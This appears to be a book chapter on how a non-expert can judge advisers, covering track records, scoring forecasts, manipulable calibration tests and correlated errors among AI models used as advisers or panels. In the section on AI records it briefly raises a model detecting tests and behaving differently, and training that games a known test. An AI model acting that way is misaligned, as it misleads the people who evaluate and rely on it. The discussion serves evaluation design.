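Goldman thinks an adviser's past performance may be the best evidence a novice can get. A layperson can check some predictions by waiting for the predicted day, as in his eclipse example, and an astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly must know something other people don't.

Repairs work the same way. Few people know how to fix a broken air conditioner, but anyone can see whether it runs after a technician has worked on it. Goldman adds that many questions of this kind have thousands of possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. If a competent doctor picks the right drug out of 10,000 half the time and a quack picks at random, the doctor is 5,000 times as likely to be right on any one try. On a yes-or-no question, an expert is at most twice as likely to be right as someone tossing a coin, so a record of such answers has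 to be much longer to be equally strong evidence of expertise.

The principal often has no access to an adviser's record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often two expert witnesses have been right before. Credentials partly fill this gap. Once somebody has verified a few experts by their results, those experts can train students, who probably acquire similar knowledge, and can assess colleagues they didn't train. A degree or a licence is therefore indirect evidence of a record, and its value depends on how well somebody checked the first experts. Credentials do little to help a principal choose between two people who both have them, as when Churchill had to choose between Lindemann and Tizard, who were both eminent scientists.

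### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen about as often as they predict. For example, it should rain on about 80 per cent of the days when they gave an 80 per cent chance of rain. (Kitcher's "direct calibration" uses the word in a different sense.) The *Brier score* is a fuller measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

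Suppose three people forecast rain for the same ten days, five of which turn out wet:

| Forecaster | Forecast for five days, four of them wet | Forecast for five days, one of them wet | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | yes | 0.16 |
| Carla | 100% | 0% | no | 0.20 |

In the first group of days, Ben's error is 0.2 on each of the four wet days and 0.8 on the dry one, so his squared errors add up to 4 × 0.04 + 0.64, or 0.8. The other group gives the same total, so his average squared error over the ten days is 1.6/10, or 0.16. Anna is perfectly calibrated, but she knows only how often it rains in general, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Carla is badly overconfident, but she scores better than Anna because she can tell wet days from dry ones as well as Ben can. Letting Carla place bets would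 still be risky for a principal, because she would stake any amount on forecasts that are wrong one time in five.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose one adviser is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and another on 70 per cent. Telling them apart reliably takes about 290 checked answers from each. The usual formula is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

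This calculation assumes that the two advisers answer separate sets of questions. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the risk of seeing a difference between equally good advisers, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real difference. An adviser who makes one checkable forecast a month would need 24 years to build such a record.

A principal who has to choose today can manage with less certainty. If each adviser has answered only 20 questions, picking the one with more right answers, and tossing a coin if they tie, will identify the better adviser about three-quarters of the time. Asking both advisers the same questions can also reduce the number needed. About 80 shared questions are enough if the stronger adviser gets right everything that the weaker one does, but sharing questions doesn't reduce the number if their mistakes are unrelated.

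All of this assumes that the principal chose which advisers to compare before seeing their results. If 100 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one gets nine or more right. A principal who hears only about that person is likely to mistake them for an expert.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

An adviser may also aim to pass the principal's test rather than to be accurate. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a test for weather forecasters. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is practically certain to pass it in the long run. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass, whatever the weather, by making some forecasts at random.

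*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) illustrates the idea with an easier test, which checks only that the average forecast is close to the proportion of wet days. The forecaster keeps a running total, adding each forecast and subtracting 1 for each wet day. The forecast is 50 per cent when the total is zero, as it is at the start, 100 per cent when the total is below zero, and 0 when it is above. If it rains on the first day, the total becomes −0.5, so the next forecast is 100 per cent. The total then stays at −0.5 if it rains again and rises to 0.5 if it doesn't. Because the total never gets further than 0.5 from zero, the average forecast after 100 days is within half a percentage point of the true proportion of wet days, even if the forecaster knows nothing about predicting the weather.

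A more demanding test would catch this trick. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that there is a trick for *every* test that meets these conditions:

- A forecaster who reports the true probabilities is very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. The tester therefore assumes nothing about how the weather works.
- The tester judges only by the forecasts made so far and what then happened.
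- The forecaster knows the test or, if the tester will pick one at random, knows the odds of each.

Suppose a true expert has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing the test. Then an ignorant forecaster can randomise their forecasts so that their own chance of passing is as close to 95 per cent as they like, whatever happens and however much data the tester collects. The proof treats the weather as the choice of an imaginary opponent. If the forecaster knew the odds with which this opponent was choosing, they could announce those odds and pass at least 95 per cent of the time. So the forecaster has a good reply to every random strategy the opponent might use. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the forecaster therefore has a single random strategy that does almost as well against anything the opponent does.

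A tester can defeat such tricks by demanding a complete theory at the start, with a probability of rain for each day after every possible history. The tester can then consider what the theory implies about situations that haven't arisen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass. But Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, points out that no such test exists if the tester must reach a verdict by a date fixed in advance, as most principals must.

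The tester can also assume something about the world. Pomatto gives an example of what goes wrong without such an assumption. Suppose forecasters pass if they gave the actual outcome a higher probability than a fixed benchmark forecast did. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 1,024 ways. An ignorant forecaster starts with the benchmark's probabilities, picks one of these sequences at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability among the rest. Every other sequence is now slightly more probable than in the benchmark, so the forecaster fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A tester could require forecasters to beat the benchmark by a clear margin, but would then fail a true expert whenever the benchmark was nearly right.

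Pomatto has the tester reject any forecast that conflicts with an accepted theory of the subject, and use an average over all the possibilities the theory allows as the benchmark. This works if the average differs clearly from each of those possibilities. The tester must already know something, however, and Olszewski and Sandroni remark that a tester who knew enough, for instance that the data came from repeated tosses of one coin, could learn the odds without an expert. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, finds a similar pattern for testers who begin with beliefs about how likely each possible process is. Under fairly general conditions, these testers can usually tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones, and they reject true experts mainly when they would quickly have learned the true probabilities on their own.

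These theorems may matter little for a human adviser, since few economists use a randomised strategy to look calibrated. They are more worrying for a system that a company has trained to score well on a known test. Such training might produce good calibration without much knowledge of the subject, like Anna's about rain.

### Testing two forecasters against each other

Testing a forecaster is much easier when there is a second one to compare. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, assume that one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities and the other doesn't. The tester multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened and chooses the forecaster with the larger product. The uninformed forecaster has no strategy that is sure to win, and is unlikely to win unless their forecasts were close to the true probabilities in all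 but a limited number of periods. In that case, the principal loses little by choosing them.

The method still produces a ranking when neither forecaster knows the truth. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, while one forecaster always gives 60 per cent and the other always gives 10 per cent. A wet day favours the first forecaster by 0.6 to 0.1, and a dry day favours the second by 0.9 to 0.4. After five wet days and five dry ones, multiplying the ratios gives about 135 to 1 in favour of the first. That forecaster is still wrong every day, so a principal can learn from the ratio whom to prefer but not how far to rely on them. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also prove that this ratio is essentially the only basis for a comparison that meets a few natural requirements, such as ignoring the forecasters' names.

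Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, extend the calibration test by grouping periods according to what both forecasters said. If one forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that unemployment will rise and the other gives 30 per cent, the tester looks at all the periods with that pair of forecasts. Unemployment cannot have risen in both 40 and 30 per cent of them, so if the same disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster must fail. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster will fail unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense, though not necessarily improbable.

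If all the forecasters are ignorant, Feinberg and Stewart can still make it very hard for two of them to pass together, but only with a stricter test that some true experts would fail. This protection also depends on the forecasters choosing their random forecasts independently. If they coordinate, they can act as one forecaster and all pass. Two AI advisers built on the same model might come close to coordinating without intending to deceive, so a principal testing one system against another should pick a rival from a different developer.

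### How early luck can mislead a whole field

Even an honest record can mislead people if everyone acts on it too soon. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads, with six possible rates from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their credences, some more carefully than others. They can all see how well their colleagues have predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists learn only from their own tosses. In the other, most of them also move partway towards the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. The group they consult ranges from the top 5 per cent to the top half, depending on the scientist.

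Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, this made the community less accurate on average, although one would expect it to help the careless scientists catch up. It also greatly weakened the link between being widely consulted and being accurate. Huang's explanation is that some scientists have good records early on through luck, and everyone moves towards their opinions. Opinions then become so similar that the scientists can no longer be told apart by their records. For example, if the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a scientist who expects 72 per cent has a Brier score only 0.0004 worse, on average, than one who expects 70. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 16,000 tosses.

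Huang then tried two remedies. When everyone waited 50 rounds before listening to anybody, accuracy improved greatly once they started listening. When half the scientists chose whom to consult at random, accuracy improved less. Huang doubts that either remedy is easy in practice, because data are often expensive and no individual scientist gains by listening to people with poor records.

The model is very simple, and a principal who only reads two advisers' records does not set off the process it describes. But the process does affect principals who rely on prestige, because that prestige may have come from a few early successes that everyone else then copied. In a similar model by Bruner and Holman, which Huang discusses, scientists learn slowly whom to consult, and the most reliable observers do come to inform the others. So how quickly people act on a record seems to matter a good deal.

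### Whether a novice can judge a record

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes the more basic objection that it takes expertise to apply any of Goldman's five kinds of evidence well. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not that the old ones needed replacing. To find out, the driver would have to compare many drivers who had been randomly assigned to mechanics. In public controversies, the record itself is usually in dispute. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about whether Covid lockdowns did more good than harm. Researchers haven't even settled how the 2008 recession affected the number of deaths, although deaths are among the easiest things to measure. Dishonest parties also deliberately make the record harder to interpret.

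Levy thinks credentials are no better, because in long-running disputes both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign against climate science. In Levy's view, people use credentials and Goldman's other evidence to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, and someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions will end up trusting the wrong experts, however conscientiously they check. He compares novices who pick a side to Ballantyne's trespassing specialists, and considers the novices' judgement at least as unreliable. He would rather societies reformed their institutions to make reliable sources easier to recognise.

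Levy concedes that some records are easy for anyone to understand, but he answers that disputes about these don't last, because "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". That is plausible for famous controversies, which survive partly because nobody can settle them by checking a record. It is much less plausible for a particular principal's choices, where often nobody has collected a record because nobody asked the advisers to commit to predictions. A finance minister can require two forecasters to write down each month their probabilities for things that a clerk can check, such as whether unemployment will rise next quarter. If they agree beforehand on which published figure will count, neither can dispute the result later. The minister still has to trust the clerk and the statistics office, as Levy would point out, but it is much easier to find someone who can copy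 down a number than to find a good economist.

Levy's objection is harder to answer when the minister moves from these questions to the one that matters. A forecaster who predicts next quarter's unemployment well may not predict the effects of a higher minimum wage well, and it takes some economics to judge how closely the two are related. In 1942, a count of bombers would eventually have shown whether Lindemann or Tizard was better at forecasting production, but not which of them understood German morale.

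### The record of an AI system

A decision-maker can compare AI advisers much more finely than human ones, because an AI adviser can answer test questions in bulk. Telling an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time from one who is right 79 per cent takes more than 25,000 answers from each, and no minister will ever get that many from a human expert. With a language model, getting the answers is easier than finding enough questions whose correct answers are known.

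It is also harder to be sure that the model hasn't seen those questions, because language models learn from enormous collections of text that may include a published test and its answers. Suppose a model can answer 70 per cent of such questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a third of the test questions from its training data. It will get that third right and 70 per cent of the rest, for a score of 80 per cent. Adding more questions from the same source won't reveal the problem, because memorisation affects them equally.

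Forecasts avoid this, since the outcome of next month's election cannot be in the training data. That makes Goldman's kind of evidence especially useful for AI systems, because a model can make hundreds of forecasts in a few hours and many of them can be checked within weeks. The number of forecasts can overstate the amount of evidence, though. Suppose a model answers ten questions on each of 30 topics, and its results within a topic have a correlation of 0.5 because, for example, one surprise decision by a central bank can make all its interest rate forecasts wrong. The 300 answers then provide only about as much evidence as 55 unrelated questions (300 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5).

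In a fair comparison, AI and human forecasters should answer the same questions on the same day, before anyone knows the answers. The comparison should also account for what each side could look up. A model that repeats a betting market's current odds will score about as well as the market, but a principal who could have read the odds directly gains nothing from it. Furman's high opinion of Claude may well be right, but it isn't a scored record that a layperson could use.

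Developers also replace their models every few months, so the model that made a two-year economic forecast may be out of use long before anyone can check the forecast. Goldman's argument about students helps somewhat, since a new model from the same company has probably kept much of its predecessor's ability. But the company may have changed many things at once, and a model that is better on average can be worse in the one field the principal cares about. Repeating the test on each new version is safer, and it takes little effort if the questions are still secret. Long-range forecasts cannot be retested this way, so for those the principal has only the record of older models to go on.

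A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. A person on probation may do this too, but usually can't keep it up for years, whereas a model could be given only recognisable tests before its release. One precaution is to collect part of the record from ordinary work. If a ministry asks its AI adviser for dozens of estimates a week, someone can later check a random sample against the published figures, and nothing in the requests will have marked them as a test.

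Even with these precautions, a good record on questions that can be checked does not guarantee good advice on questions that can't, and it may be a weaker guide for AI systems than for people. We know from experience roughly which human abilities go together. An economist who forecasts inflation well, for example, is probably at least competent on wages. We have less experience of this kind with language models, which can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar to a layperson. Levy uses ChatGPT as an example of an easy case because anyone can see when it breaks down and produces nonsense, but a system that is working normally can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

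### Outside evaluation as a credential

An AI system has no medical degree or professional licence, and its developer's test results are a poor substitute because the developer chooses which ones to publish. Trying 100 versions of a system on a short test and reporting the best score is much like picking the luckiest of 100 guessers. An outside evaluator can do better by choosing the test in advance and publishing the result of every attempt.

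An evaluator can certify how a specific version of a system, with specific tools and instructions, scored on certain kinds of question. The certificate is more useful if the evaluator wrote the questions and kept them secret, or asked about events that had not yet happened, and if human experts answered the same questions. It should also list the kinds of question on which the system did badly, since Lange's conditions for deferring to AI require users to know about recurring errors and the limits of the tested field. Somebody then has to confirm that the version on sale is the one the evaluator tested.

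A doctor's licence can last for decades because doctors change slowly, but an AI system's certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model, and perhaps when the principal connects it to new sources of information. The certificate also isn't evidence of good judgement on questions that nobody could check. A certificate for forecasting inflation, like a record of counting bombers correctly, covers only checkable questions, and the principal still has to decide how relevant it is to the question at hand.

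As Levy would say, all this only moves the problem, because the principal now has to know which evaluator to trust. But the principal has fewer evaluators than systems to judge, and can ask them for predictions too. Before a ministry starts using a system, the evaluator could predict how often the system will be wrong on the ministry's own checkable questions over the next three months. A clerk can count the errors afterwards. An evaluator who does this for many ministries will soon have a long record that a minister can read without knowing anything about AI.

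## Counting how many advisers agree

A minister whose advisers have equally good records, or no records at all, can ask more people. Goldman shows that extra agreement is sometimes worth nothing, even though it seems safest to follow eight economists out of ten who say that a tax cut won't pay for itself. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, each follower is exactly as reliable as he is, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling a thousand followers. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four are passing on the same story.

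### When a second opinion adds evidence

Suppose the principal consults two advisers, X and Y, about H, the claim that the tax cut won't pay for itself. The principal starts with even odds on H, and each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, whether H is true or false. X is then four times as likely to endorse H if it is true as if it is false. If X endorses H, this likelihood ratio of 4 turns the principal's odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, which is a credence of 0.80.

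Now suppose that Y endorses H as well. Writing X(H) for "X endorses H", the likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

P(X(H) & Y(H) | H) / P(X(H) & Y(H) | not-H) = [P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) & not-H)].

The left-hand bracket is the 4 that the principal already has from X. The right-hand bracket is Y's contribution, and it compares how often Y agrees with X when X is right and when X is wrong. If Y agrees equally often in both cases, the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement should not make the principal more confident.

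| Y's relation to X | Y agrees when X is right | Y agrees when X is wrong | Ratio that Y adds | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.94 |
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Non-discriminating reflector | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.86 |

Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if they are as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, even if they don't always follow X. One example is a deputy who signs four out of five of X's memos without reading them. Neither the deputy's signature nor a refusal to sign helps show whether a memo is right.

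The partly independent adviser is right 80 per cent of the time overall, just like the independent one (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8). A principal who checked both advisers' records would find them equally accurate, although the independent adviser's agreement is much stronger evidence. So a principal can't work out how much weight to give a consensus from individual records, however long they are.

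The value of agreement depends on *conditional independence*, meaning that the advisers' opinions are linked only through the truth of the matter. Good advisers often agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that one copied the other. Two conditionally independent advisers who are each 80 per cent accurate give the same answer to 68 per cent of yes-or-no questions. Goldman requires only partial independence for a second opinion to add something, and describes two ways it can arise. The second adviser may reach the conclusion without relying on the first, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or the second may start from the first's reasons but look hard for objections the first never considered, and agree only after failing to find a good one. He thinks a novice can often presume something like this of scientists, who are supposed to criticise one another.

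Blackett's agreement with Tizard in 1942 is a harder case. Blackett made his own estimate, which favours independence. But he had other reasons to want the bombers elsewhere, so Churchill had to ask whether Blackett would have objected even to a correct calculation. To the extent that he would have, his objection added little to Tizard's. (Agreement between advisers who want different outcomes can be worth more for the same reason.)

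### How a minority can outweigh a majority

Suppose three advisers endorse H and one rejects it. The three are copies of a single adviser who is 80 per cent accurate, while the dissenter is independent and 85 per cent accurate. The three endorsements favour H by only 4 to 1. The dissent favours the opposite answer by 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. Starting from even odds, the principal should therefore give the minority view a credence of 5.7/(5.7 + 4), or 0.59. If the three had been independent, their endorsements would have favoured H by 64 to 1, and the minority view would have a credence of only 0.08.

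Goldman argues that a novice who knows roughly how creationists and evolutionary scientists form their beliefs need not side with the creationists, even if they outnumber the scientists. He allows that near-unanimity among experts might justify following the majority, but thinks most real disputes are more evenly divided. In those disputes, a novice who knows little about the experts' reliability and independence has no strong reason to side with the majority.

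Even when advisers are independent, a large majority in a large group can be weaker evidence than it looks. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority has about a 94 per cent chance of being right, but once the principal sees an 8–6 split, that chance falls to 84.5 per cent. Opposing votes cancel and only the margin counts, so the split is exactly as strong as agreement between two such advisers consulted alone.

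Condorcet's jury theorem dates from 1785. In its modern form, the theorem is that if advisers are independent and each is better than chance, the majority's reliability approaches certainty as their number grows. This makes AI panels look attractive, because a principal who would struggle to find nine economists at short notice can consult nine language models in a minute. However, the independence condition is hard to meet.

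### Several runs and several models

The simplest panel is one model asked the same question many times. Taking the majority answer corrects accidental slips, since a model that usually answers correctly will be right in most runs, but it doesn't correct mistakes the model has learned. If a common misconception makes a model answer a question correctly in only 30 per cent of runs, the majority answer from 51 runs will be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The principal would see a clear majority and might well take it for strong evidence.

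Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how strongly models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between different models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the majority of 32 runs of one model was right 43 per cent of the time, while a panel of four different models answering once each was right 70 per cent of the time. When Liu matched the models for accuracy, distinct models still led by 12 to 17 percentage points, so stronger models on the panel could explain only part of the gap. Different models are therefore better than repeated runs of one model, but their errors are still far from independent.

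*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether models make the same mistakes. It covers 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models that answered 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Pairs on the 71-model leaderboard did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs, and the models' deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated.

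Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

Some wrong answers would tempt anybody, including independent human experts, so even independent advisers would share more mistakes than random guessing would produce. These figures therefore don't prove that the models learned their mistakes from a common source. But if two advisers tend to choose the same wrong answers, whatever the reason, their agreement gives the principal only weak evidence that they are right.

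Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same connection with ability by another method. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would. In its simplest form it is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two independent models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions would agree about 65 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy.

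They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for those models' actual accuracy. One marker rated a small model from its own family 71 per cent correct and a more capable model from another company 67 per cent. When a principal asks one AI system to assess another, the assessment may therefore partly reflect how similar the two are.

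### Measurements on newer models

The models in both 2025 studies are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

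We can put these figures into Goldman's formula. If two advisers are each 92 per cent accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, one agrees with the other about 96 per cent of the time when the other is right and 60 per cent when the other is wrong. Their agreement then raises the principal's credence from 0.92 to only 0.95, compared with more than 0.99 if the advisers were independent. The chance of a mistake falls by about two-fifths, but a principal who assumed independence would think it had fallen by nine-tenths.

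Hossain and colleagues summarise the loss with the correction for correlated forecasts, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of advisers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, the three models are worth about 1.4 independent ones. The formula describes how much independent information a panel contains and doesn't predict how accurate its majority will be, but it shows why bigger panels help so little. However many advisers the principal adds, the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 when ρ is 0.56.

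Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss with nine slightly older models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, while the same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the humans defined the correct answer. Some of the sentences were also ambiguous, so a shared "error" may sometimes be a shared reading that most people did not choose.

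Researchers have not settled why models make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, suggests that large models absorb the same misconceptions because they all learn from much the same public text. It also points to their similar internal design and similar methods of training on human feedback. Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, may be another cause because it can pass on mistakes along with knowledge. Hard questions explain some shared errors too, but adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation between the best models in the main test by Hossain and colleagues. The evidence on feedback training is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with ability more steeply among models trained to follow instructions, but when Hossain and colleagues trained three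 small models on human preferences, the models' errors became slightly less correlated.

The higher correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 0.74 to 0.82, aren't comparable with the others, because an error there is the difference between a forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who correctly gave every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, since their errors would match on every toss. A high correlation between forecasting errors therefore partly reflects how hard the future is to predict.

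### When a panel of models helps

Agreement is much better evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose two independent advisers, each 80 per cent accurate, have to name a number, and their mistakes are spread evenly over 100 wrong values. If one is wrong, the other has only a 0.2 per cent chance of making the same mistake. If they agree, the principal's credence in their answer should therefore rise above 0.999.

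AI panels come close to this in mathematics. Liu's four models all agreed on 85 per cent of a set of 500 problems, and 99.5 per cent of those unanimous answers were right. On graduate-level science questions, however, unanimous answers were right only 77 per cent of the time. Some of the shared mistakes occurred because every model applied a convention where it didn't belong, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

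A majority of models can also do worse than the best model on the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so counting votes couldn't recover all of these right answers. To rely on the best model instead, a principal has to know which one it is, and that requires a record of each model's past accuracy.

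Some evidence suggests that a weaker adviser with different blind spots can be more useful than another strong one. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models and used 160 older questions to fit a formula for combining them. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and hardly took account of individual accuracy. On 94 newer questions, it had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average (lower is better). That is a large improvement, but always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, so it is weak evidence for using the method. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of GPT, Claude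 and Grok alone. Diversity helps only if the principal can combine the answers without letting weak advisers outvote strong ones.

### How people respond to a panel

Most principals won't multiply likelihood ratios. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested what people do instead in *More Isn't Always Better*, with 348 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each one, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then answered again.

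The advisers were decision trees rather than language models. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction based on the features that had influenced the tree most. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people react to agreement between AI advisers, but not about how often language models share mistakes.

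Participants were right 64 per cent of the time before they saw any advice. In the income task, their final accuracy was 73.7 per cent with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one. Accuracy was also higher with three advisers than with one in the dating task, but there was no clear difference in predicting reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

The way the panel divided mattered more than its size. With five advisers, participants whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to the majority's answer this often:

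| Task | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Unanimity also made participants more confident. This was often justified, because unanimous panels were more accurate than divided ones, but participants also followed unanimous panels that were wrong. In the income task with three advisers, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers gave the same wrong answer, compared with 60 per cent when one adviser dissented from a wrong majority.

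Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissent usefully relieves the pressure to conform, but it also made participants less willing to accept correct advice. With three advisers in the income task, participants switched to a correct majority answer 90 per cent of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 46 per cent when one dissented. In the five-adviser panels, participants still improved on their first answers when one adviser dissented, but a three–two split left them no more accurate than before and often less confident. So dissent made people more cautious without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

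In a further experiment with three advisers, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style. This had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often participants followed the advice. The timing of agreement may matter more. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), AI agents that came to agree one after another could make people more confident, as if evidence were accumulating, although the information had not changed.

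### Testing whether advisers are independent

A principal can also use Goldman's formula to decide what to measure. Suppose a ministry asks X and Y separately 200 yes-or-no questions with known answers. X gets 160 right, and Y agrees on 144 of those, or 90 per cent. Y also agrees on 24 of X's 40 mistakes, or 60 per cent. Y's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that X is right by 90/60, or 1.5.

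The result will be rough, because it depends on how Y behaves in only the 40 cases where X was wrong. With so few cases, an observed rate of 60 per cent could easily reflect a true rate of 45 or 75, which would put the ratio anywhere from 1.2 to 2. An adviser who is 98 per cent accurate would make only four mistakes in 200 questions. Testing the independence of very good advisers therefore takes thousands of questions, and in practice only AI systems can answer that many.

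*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues that shared mistakes on easy questions are especially strong evidence that advisers are not independent, since independent advisers would seldom fail on the same ones. For multiple-choice questions, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models choose the same wrong option with how often other models choose it. This helps to distinguish a link between two particular advisers from a wrong option that misleads models in general.

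A principal without an answer key can check whether advisers disagree less often than independent advisers would. Five independent advisers who are each 80 per cent accurate should be unanimous on only about a third of yes-or-no questions. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortfall of disagreement a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence of dependence, once the principal has allowed for easy questions and differences in accuracy. But a dissent deficit doesn't show whether any one answer is correct, because a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong. High agreement is also no substitute for an answer key. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions and agreed with one another much more closely than with human raters.

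A principal can also ask how each adviser reached the answer. Giving the advisers different evidence, such as tax records for one and household surveys for another, and keeping each from seeing the other's answer is better than just buying from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers as between models from the same one. If Y's job is to review X's work, the ministry can slip in some answers it knows are wrong and count how many Y approves. A reviewer that approves those as readily as the correct ones is a non-discriminating reflector.

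Human advisers need the same scrutiny once they use AI. Two economists who would have made different mistakes ten years ago may now both start by asking the same model, so their agreement may be little better as evidence than the model's answer alone. The minister should find out whether each economist wrote down an estimate before consulting the model.

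## Checking advice without the skill to produce it

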